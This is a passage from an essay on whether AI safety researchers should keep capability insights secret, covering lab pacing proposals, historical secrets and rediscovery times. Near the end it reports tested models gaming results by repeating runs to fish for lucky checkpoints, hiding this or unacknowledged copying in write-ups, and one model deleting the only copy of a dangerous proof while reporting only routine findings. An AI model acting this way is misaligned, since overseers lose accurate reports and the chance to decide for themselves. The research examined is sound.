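The labs have the same weakness. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI's builders that progress might soon have to slow, and that no lab could risk slowing down alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324, among them Pachocki,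 Amodei and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The letter attracted attention because its signatories build frontier AI, which supports 307th's point about credibility.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, strongly endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressing that it asks for ways to coordinate later and not for a slower pace now. 307th had quoted him as a leading advocate of individual withdrawal. People who disagree about whether individual researchers should stay silent can evidently agree on preparing a way to slow development together. The letter covers how fast companies develop AI and does not address what researchers may publish.

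In November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but would still restrain companies. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training runs and releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs. A company whose model reached a set level of capability without adequate safeguards could not go ahead, and it would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

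Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which he says it may lengthen, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait fairly reflects how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise while its rivals have promised less. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that it doesn't include a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement.

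Some critics of unilateral restraint also oppose collective restraint. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a world government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei's later proposal gives more power to government, but Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. That may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

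None of Amodei's five principles, as he and Parekh describe them, would stop a researcher from publishing a capability insight. Where they address openness, they favour it by requiring companies to disclose serious incidents. Amodei also says one benefit of Anthropic's existence is that it publishes safety methods other companies can adopt. Only the ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would cover ideas themselves.

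Amodei's plan could still make publishing less dangerous. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, but he now prefers limits based on what a model can do. A better algorithm weakens a limit on computing power, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, but not a limit on capability, because a company that reaches that limit sooner still has to stop there until its safeguards are ready. A published insight would then do the most harm in the hands of developers the law doesn't cover, such as those in countries that haven't joined.

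## Do safety researchers hold ideas that would advance AI?

People who argue for silence assume that safety researchers sometimes have ideas that AI companies would want and don't already have. This is hard to verify, because outsiders can't count ideas that have been kept secret.

### The selection problem

Outsiders hear about a capability insight if its author publishes it, if it leaks, or if somebody else publishes it and the author says they had it first. Researchers who worry about capabilities publish the ideas they consider harmless, so the public record probably understates what they know. Claims to have had an idea first tend to overstate it, because anyone can make one. Leahy, for example, never named the second advance that he said EleutherAI had kept quiet, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was an advance. Conjecture wrote in its policy that some of its employees were certain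 to work on dangerous projects, but only its staff know what came of them.

Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that alignment researchers who say they hold a dangerous idea look both clever and responsible, and that nobody can prove them wrong. Traders who think a share is overpriced can bet against it, but nobody can bet against a secret idea, so Beren expected people to overrate such ideas.

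Beren had often heard people call an idea "super infohazardous", then later learned that it had been in the machine learning literature for years, with mixed results. They usually hadn't searched the literature, since searching seems a waste of time for an idea they don't mean to pursue. Failed experiments are hard to publish, so even an idea that is missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students tried without success.

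Beren's testimony is useful because it comes from someone who saw some of the withheld ideas, but only those that people were willing to reveal. Those who guarded their ideas most strictly, perhaps with good reason, would not have told Beren.

Beren wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already reasonably well known, and has no use for safety. Few withheld ideas could meet this standard, because researchers would have to do the capabilities work they are trying to avoid to get the evidence, and only a few companies can afford to do that work at the largest scale.

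### Reasons to doubt that the secrets matter

MIRI is the natural place to look for important secrets, but its main private programme had largely failed by 2020. Thomas Kwa later spent a year on another MIRI team, under Soares. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he concluded, "Because we were stuck, the infohazards are probably not severe".

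That inference is weaker than it looks. The team was trying to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking, and an idea could be useless for that work and still help a company train a better model. Kwa also says Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because they were close to capability insights, so Kwa had not heard most of the ideas he was judging.

MIRI feared that its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI, and Thomas Kwa roughly estimated this risk in the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. He guessed a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he put the chance of its spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if members talked to many people without publishing. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that it was useful and would spread. Kwa had earlier put the chance of usefulness at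 45%, which would make the combined chance about 7% to 23%, but he lowered it after a year of little progress. Even a few percent is a lot if the harm is as large as MIRI feared.

Soares replied that he had never been sure his ideas worked. He thought he might have some that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but he said this was very different from being confident in any of them. "Most ideas don't work!" he wrote. This makes his caution easier to defend, because he has to show only a small chance of a large harm. It also means that MIRI's secrecy is very weak evidence that it had found anything.

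A critic in the thread on Leake's post asked for examples. The critic thought that alignment work had produced very few capability insights, possibly none, and that a few clear cases would do more to discourage publishing than a general argument. The critic suggested that if Leake knew of cases too dangerous to mention, Leake could say so and let a trusted third party check them.

Leake thinks that pointing to a published idea can still do harm, which would be a reason to refuse to give examples. *What are information hazards*, a forum introduction to Bostrom's paper, explains that he called this an "attention hazard". An adversary has countless possibilities to search through, and a list of examples would shorten the search. But people who have no examples can give the same reason. A third party could at least check whether a researcher has any. Researchers could also leave a sealed, dated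 description with someone they trust, to be opened once another group publishes the idea. That would show who had the idea first, although it wouldn't help with ideas that nobody else ever finds.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers developed at least one method that is now in nearly every major chatbot, so the critic's "possibly none" is too strong. Christiano started working full time on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI in 2017. He wanted a basic working version so that researchers could see how it failed and build harder alignment methods on top of it. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use ratings from real people instead of simulated ones. A larger team applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano's team then refined it until it seemed ready for products, and colleagues began adding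 it to them. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Anthropic used it in Claude.

Companies took the whole technique from this work, including the step where a second model learns to predict people's ratings, whereas Fu and colleagues had to draw their own inferences from the induction-head study.

People disagree about how much it sped up AI. In 2023 Christiano defended the research and argued that the method was not very important commercially at that point. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method once they needed it. In a footnote he guessed that his work on it, together with early language model training at OpenAI, put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and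 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One commenter thought this was far too low. They believed that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT surprised people because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed earlier progress. He added that if every such event got this much credit, the total would far exceed all actual investment.

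Christiano is right that the commenter gave one method credit for several changes. But he was assessing his own work, and the commenter recalled that Christiano had earlier thought the method unlikely to have so large an effect. Even by Christiano's own estimate, a researcher working on alignment was among the hundred people who did most to advance AI. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that safety researchers have nothing capabilities researchers want.

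The case is weaker evidence about withholding. OpenAI's safety researchers worked on this method openly, at a company that was building the models it improved. We can't infer from this whether someone at a small nonprofit is withholding an equally useful idea.

### Interpretability and new architectures

The induction-head study remains the best-documented case of an interpretability finding that contributed to model design, although its contribution was smaller than it first appears. Fu and colleagues used two toy tasks to design H3. The marker task came from the work on induction heads, but they cite a different source for the other task, associative recall. In associative recall, the model sees a list of letters paired with numbers and has to supply the number that goes with a given letter. H3 got 99.8% of these right, compared with 86% and 78% for the older state space models.

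*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which introduced another replacement for attention, identifies associative recall in particular as the task that guided H3's design. Its tests for choosing between designs are "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including the induction-head study. The Hyena team made the tasks harder by using much longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and found differences between architectures that the easier versions had hidden. Hyena was the only design that solved the task in one of the harder comparisons.

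Both teams therefore took a quick test from interpretability, along with a reason to trust it. Engineers could already have asked a small model to recall a token, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gave them reason to think that a model that failed would also be worse at real language. Its evidence for this was causal only in small models without the usual extra layers, and correlational in larger ones. The designers used the test anyway, because a toy task takes very little compute and they could check the result on ordinary text.

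Cases from 2025 and 2026 are less clear. Nvidia's hybrid models belong to the same family of architectures as H3, but they also build on much other work. It is debatable whether trained steering vectors are a safety technique that helps capabilities or an ordinary training technique that safety researchers also like. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles, is a better candidate for a safety technique that helps capabilities. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lists it among the methods that make models more useful without making their initial training more efficient.

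### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Withholding only the important ideas requires somebody to recognise them before anyone has built them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well experts can do something similar. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The experts then had to say which method had performed better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

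Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics they knew. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each question. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, slightly below chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen using the same answers, raised the score only to 60%.

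The researchers also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding and summarising papers. This system got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right. It got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, each of which included at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. The researchers then tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that other scientists had already implemented. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging but not firm evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

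In some ways, the experts had a harder task than a researcher deciding whether to publish. They spent minutes on other people's ideas, while an author may have thought about an idea for months. Most of the ideas had also been good enough for a conference paper, which removed the obvious failures. But the experts only had to predict the results of a specific experiment that someone had already run, while a researcher deciding whether to withhold an idea has to predict what others will do with it over several years. There is little reason to expect people who do no better than chance on the first task to be good at the second.

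Researchers may also err towards too much secrecy. Wen and colleagues found that human experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex method failed. Safety researchers who work on mathematical theory may overrate their own ideas in the same way.

AI models may eventually help safety researchers judge which of their ideas would advance AI. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that compact models, once trained for the task, can predict research success as well as frontier models or better. A researcher might run such a model without showing the idea to a company or a colleague. But Wen and colleagues' system gives predictions without usable reasons, and it is meant to speed up AI research by helping people choose which ideas to try first. Both teams suggest using their predictors to train AI systems that invent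 research ideas. A tool that could reliably identify which ideas to withhold would be just as valuable to a lab looking for its next improvement.

Early tests of an idea can be misleading, as the history of human feedback shows. Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried a prototype on the language models of the time, and it didn't look promising enough to scale up. A careful researcher could reasonably have concluded then that the idea wasn't dangerous.

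### A few ideas account for most of the gains

Whether a few withheld ideas could matter also depends on how progress is spread across ideas. Gundlach and colleagues studied this for language model training between 2012 and 2023, measuring each improvement by how much computation it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

They first took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most made little difference, and no single change since the transformer's invention halved the computing needed. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer itself, gives a total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

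Then they trained models of several sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They extrapolated this to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
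| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply together to about 3,360, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's share, for example, is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or 72%.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 published models, credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Both studies found that the transformer mattered more than any ordinary improvement, but their estimates of its contribution differ widely.

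If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, nearly all withheld ideas are modest, and whether withholding does much good depends on the rare exception. A record with no very important ideas then proves little, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned. If 3% of safety researchers' ideas were very important, a hundred ideas would still include none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 1%, this would happen 37% of the time. The critic of Leake's post anticipated this argument and replied that anyone who relies on rare, huge insights still has to explain why safety researchers would be the ones to find them. That demand is fair, since the transformer came from Google and the Chinchilla result from DeepMind, and in both cases the researchers were trying to build better models.

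Chinchilla suggests that safety staff can sometimes recognise an important idea. Leahy had heard that some people at DeepMind wanted to withhold the paper, which on this estimate was the second most important advance of the period. But they would have been reacting to finished experiments, and Leahy's account is second-hand.

It is harder for a safety researcher to judge whether an untested idea would advance AI, because the most important improvements may look ordinary in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. So a nonprofit that tries its idea on a small model and sees no benefit can't conclude that the idea is safe to publish. A frontier lab that reads about the idea could test it on a large model, and would gain the most if it worked.

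Gundlach and colleagues also leave out the kinds of progress to which safety researchers have contributed most. They count only savings in initial training, which excludes human feedback and constitutional AI. It also excludes reasoning models, which grew out of the chain-of-thought prompting that EleutherAI kept quiet. The paper cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute.

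### The defence that nobody would care

Some alignment researchers publish because they expect capabilities researchers to ignore them. One LessWrong writer who works on the theory of abstraction called this the "Nobody Cares" model. In this model, most engineers follow whatever is popular or immediately useful, so a theoretical post without an impressive demonstration reaches almost none of them. The writer guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed for some advance would shorten the time until a stranger built it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20%. They compared such work to a useful software library that hardly anyone finds because nobody has shown what it can do.

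Another researcher replied that the people to worry about are those looking for a specific idea they need, not the engineers who follow trends. In the researcher's analogy, the fastest vehicle in the world is a train, and the newspapers are full of a rival's better train. Someone trying to build the first rocket needs heat-resistant tiles, so they will search the obscure literature on tiles instead of reading about trains, and will recognise a good tile without a demonstration. This largely persuaded the writer who had made the original argument, because so little technical work existed on abstraction that anyone looking for it could plausibly find the writer's.

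The rocket example also weakens Beren's test that an idea must work at scale before anyone calls it dangerous, because the first parts of a rocket don't make any vehicle faster. A commenter on Beren's essay said that one correct piece of a theory of the brain may likewise do nothing impressive until somebody has the others. The commenter also thought that the right idea for the next big change in AI had probably already been proposed and ignored. If so, a stranger who repeats it does little harm, but a prominent scientist who endorses it in a conference speech, or releases working code, might do a great deal.

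A third researcher pointed out another difficulty with the defence. If nobody cares about the work, it is hard to see how it will help alignment, since whoever builds advanced AI has to know about it and the field has to attract talented people. One answer is that people who already take the alignment problem seriously will know what to search for, but the rocket builder also knows what to search for.

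Waiting to withhold an idea until it is obviously important is also risky, because the researcher may already have published most of the steps leading to it. One commenter imagined a researcher who posts harmless steps for years and stops only when the last one would clearly advance capabilities. Anyone who has read the earlier posts may be able to work out the last step.

Obscurity protects an idea even less when AI systems can read the papers. Wen and colleagues' system searches for papers and summarises their full text. In a test on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without special training scored 38.8% with only the abstracts and 53% with summaries of whole papers, which preserve details such as which part of a method made the difference. A participant in the "Nobody Cares" thread had already warned that an AI has time to read everything a researcher writes. Another considered this a minor worry, because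 a system able to take over the world could work out the ideas for itself. That argument applies less to the weaker systems that now help companies with their research, because they can use an idea long before they could come up with it themselves.

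## How much delay can one researcher's silence cause?

Suppose a safety researcher does have an idea that AI companies would want, and tells nobody. This can delay dangerous AI by at most the time the idea would have saved, and the delay may be much shorter if somebody else finds the idea. A small model illustrates how these limits combine, but its inputs are invented and it is not a forecast.

### A model of the delay

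The idea puts developers who have it d months ahead of where they would be without it. Other people find it at a rate of λ per month, so they take 1/λ months on average. If the idea were public today, AI would reach a dangerous level in H months.

Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's internal numbers during training, gives a sense of what d might be. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, Muon cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. If training became about four times as efficient every year, a saving of that size would equal roughly two months of progress. The saving might be larger or smaller on a large model.

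Now suppose the gain is one-off, so that developers jump ahead by d months whenever they get the idea. If they find it before month H, dangerous AI arrives on the same date as if the researcher had published. If they find it between month H and month H + d, they reach the dangerous level at once, and the delay is the time since month H. If they haven't found it by month H + d, they reach that level without it, and the delay is the full d months.

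Silence therefore gains time only while the idea is still secret after month H, and for at most d months. The chance that it is still secret after t months is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over every moment from month H to month H + d gives

expected delay = e^(−λH) × (1 − e^(−λd)) ÷ λ

The first factor is the chance that the secret lasts until month H. The rest is the average delay if it does, which is a little less than d because somebody may still find the idea before the full delay has passed.

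Take an idea worth 2.1 months that others would need 12 months to find, on average. If dangerous AI is 24 months away, the secret has a 13.5% chance of lasting that long, and the expected delay is about 8 days. If dangerous AI is 3 months away, the chance is 78% and the expected delay is about a month and a half. Other rediscovery times give these results for the same idea:

| Average time until someone else finds it | Expected delay if H is 24 months | Expected delay if H is 3 months |
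|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Almost none | 1 day |
| 6 months | 1 day | 33 days |
| 12 months | 8 days | 46 days |
| 18 months | 16 days | 51 days |
| 48 months | 38 days | 59 days |

On these assumptions, silence helps most when dangerous AI is close, because others have little time left to find the idea. But researchers don't know H, and more people and AI systems will probably search for ideas as H shrinks, which would also shorten the rediscovery time.

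### What the model leaves out

The pattern reverses for ideas that make later research faster. Suppose an idea, such as a better tool for running experiments, would speed up all AI research by 10%. If it stays secret for a year, dangerous AI arrives about 1.1 months later, because researchers never recover the time they lost working at the slower pace. This holds even if somebody rediscovers the idea long before dangerous AI arrives. With the same 12-month average for rediscovery, the expected delay is about 30 days if dangerous AI is 24 months away and only 8 days if it is 3 months away. Whether it is too early to bother with secrecy therefore depends on the kind of idea a researcher has.

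Publishing a striking result can also persuade companies to spend billions more on computers. In that case, it brings dangerous AI closer than the idea's technical value alone would, and d is too small. But d is too large if rivals can get the same improvement from a different idea.

The idea may leak, or someone else who knows it may publish it, and either would shorten the delay. A frontier lab may also find the idea and use it without telling anyone. The researcher has no way of knowing this and may keep quiet for years, which hinders alignment research somewhat but no longer delays the lab.

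### How long discoveries stay unique

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

Lists of discoveries that more than one person made independently can't show how quickly someone else would find a typical secret idea, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They also leave out people who would have made a discovery a year later if they hadn't read about it first.

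In 1963, the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price modelled discovery as a thousand blindfolded pickers each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples attract no picker, 368 attract one, 184 attract two and 61 attract three. The last two figures are close to Merton and Barber's count of 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times, although Price was free to choose the number of apples. If the comparison holds, about 58% of the ideas that anyone found had a single discoverer, so a researcher who assumes that someone else is about to find the same thing would be wrong more often than right.

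Better evidence comes from ideas that people kept secret, and cryptography has several. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis had it, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman came up with the same method as Cocks in 1977.

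IBM kept a secret for longer. By 1974 its researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how they scramble slightly different messages, but they kept quiet after talking to the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique about 16 years later, in 1990.

These delays are much longer than any in the table, but few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s. AI now has far more researchers and far more money. The cases are also a biased sample, since people probably wouldn't have written about a secret that someone else found within weeks.

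The model also keeps λ constant, but rediscovery rates change over time. Gregor Mendel openly published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them for 34 years. In 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same pattern within a few months of each other. By then, biologists knew about chromosomes and were looking for a theory of this kind.

A similar case in AI is backpropagation, the method of working out how much each number inside a network contributed to an error. Paul Werbos described the essentials in his 1974 thesis. In the mid-1980s several people discovered it independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. An idea may therefore seem safely withheld for a decade before several people find it at about the same time, once they have the computers or data to make it useful.

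### GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 to be published was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months.

Neither number is a rediscovery time, because OpenAI's paper was already public. Most of the wait for a copy came from the cost of computing and the shortage of people who could train such a large model, and a nonprofit researcher's silence doesn't affect either one. Cottier estimated the total computing cost of GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, at about $49 million, and that of Meta's copy two years later at about $6 million.

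Google and DeepMind already had the computers and engineers to build such a model, but they hadn't realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on these scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. These are one researcher's judgements about something that didn't happen, and the range is wide enough to cover most of the table above.

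Cottier found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its imitators more than any other factor he studied, including donated computing and free software. A company therefore probably cannot slow its rivals much by hiding its methods while advertising its results. He estimated, however, that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and he thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

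OpenAI tried to hide the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, which it announced on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. But it didn't explain the training in detail, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek's paper described a fairly simple method, in which a strong language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and is rewarded for getting them right. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar model in the same week.

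Without an announcement, the idea would probably have stayed secret for longer than four months. Reuters had reported on an early version of OpenAI's project, then known as Q*, in November 2023, so OpenAI had some form of the idea for at least ten months before it announced o1. No other company released a comparable model in that time. After OpenAI announced that the approach worked, two companies matched it by January. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 less of an independent discovery.

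The gap between the leading models and their competitors has stayed short. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the company's own estimate put the model three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That estimate covers the whole model, not any single idea. But a company that reaches the same performance within six months has either found the leaders' secret ideas or managed without them, and in both cases secrecy delayed that company by at most six months.

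### Two labs with the same proof

On two occasions in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the same mathematical result at almost the same time. The first result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a refutation by an internal Claude model, went online within about a day.

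The same thing happened a month later with VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November.

Neither result is a method for building AI, and the 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The cases matter here only as evidence of how close together in time two labs' discoveries can be.

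Even for that purpose, both cases should be discounted somewhat. Each involved a famous, precisely stated problem, so the labs knew what to look for, whereas nobody has a list of undiscovered capability insights. Publication dates can also be closer together than the discoveries, because a lab that learns of a rival's result has reason to publish quickly. Anthropic dated its model's discovery of the core 3-SAT algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

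The labs may not have worked independently either. *OpenAI and Anthropic models simultaneously refuted the exponential time hypothesis* (Samoylova, 2026), a Russian news report, described the two refutations as independent, but an earlier case shows how hard independence is to establish. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year working on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had solved a version of the problem. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays his account of a call in which he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that his recent prompts could not have influenced the model.

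Whoever is right in the dispute, a researcher who works out a capability insight in conversation with a frontier lab's model has already sent it to the lab's servers and has to rely on the company's promises about what happens to it.

### AI systems that search for ideas

If AI systems can find capability insights by themselves, rediscovery times could fall sharply, since a lab can run as many copies as it can afford. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and checked whether models that had never seen the SDPO paper could invent something as good.

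Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, code them, run experiments and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the part of it that followed the rules achieved 15% with equal training time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

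Both models also overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model matched the original result in any version of the test.

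This partly supports secrecy, because a secret like SDPO would have survived these particular searches. But if a model can't use an idea even when given the paper, it lacked more than the idea, and hiding the idea would have made less difference than it seems. Human engineers at a frontier lab would presumably have got it working.

The test covered one technique and gave each model a budget of a few thousand dollars. By contrast, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, so a result from October 2026 is weak evidence of whether a secret will last until 2028.

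AI systems may find some kinds of ideas much sooner than others. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents committed too early to unproductive approaches and didn't answer the questions. But the researchers who had written the two papers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* mentions a similar case, in which an AI method wrote a faster version of a small program used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The new version beat the best human one by more than 15%. Experts called its strategy similar to that of the best people "but executed better".

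A researcher might ask a few current models the question that led to the idea. If the models produce the idea straight away, it was never much of a secret. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that it is secret, because a lab may have better internal models and can query them many more times. The researcher should enter only the question, not the idea, and run the models on a machine they control if possible, for the reason Buckmaster's case suggests.

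### AI agents that withhold findings

An AI agent could also keep a dangerous discovery quiet. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested this with four models in November. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation in a single message, and they told it that such reports often leaked to the military.

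Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. There were eight main findings in each field, five of which people could use for harm as well as good. One was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompts did not label any finding as dangerous, so the model had to work that out.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when it had been told about the leaks. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one of these, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and always said so when they did.

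The scenario makes silence look unusually effective, because if nobody else could make the discovery in a lifetime, λ is practically zero and withholding gains the full value of d. A real agent at a frontier lab would have to consider that a rival's agent might find the same thing next week. The prompt also only described the findings, and a model that treated the prompt as a test might behave differently with a real proof. None of the findings came from AI research, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would hide a better way to train its successor.

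Deleting a result is also more drastic than keeping it private, because nobody can publish it later. If the agent destroys the only copy and says nothing, the people responsible for it don't know there was a decision to make.

### Physicists and the atomic bomb

Kezin and colleagues compare their agents with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could break up another atom, and the reaction would grow. Szilard patented the idea the next year and later assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, though he didn't yet know which element would work.

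In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin, and in January they published the result. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that uranium might be the element he needed. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the extra neutrons, and suggested that physicists might withhold such results from publication.

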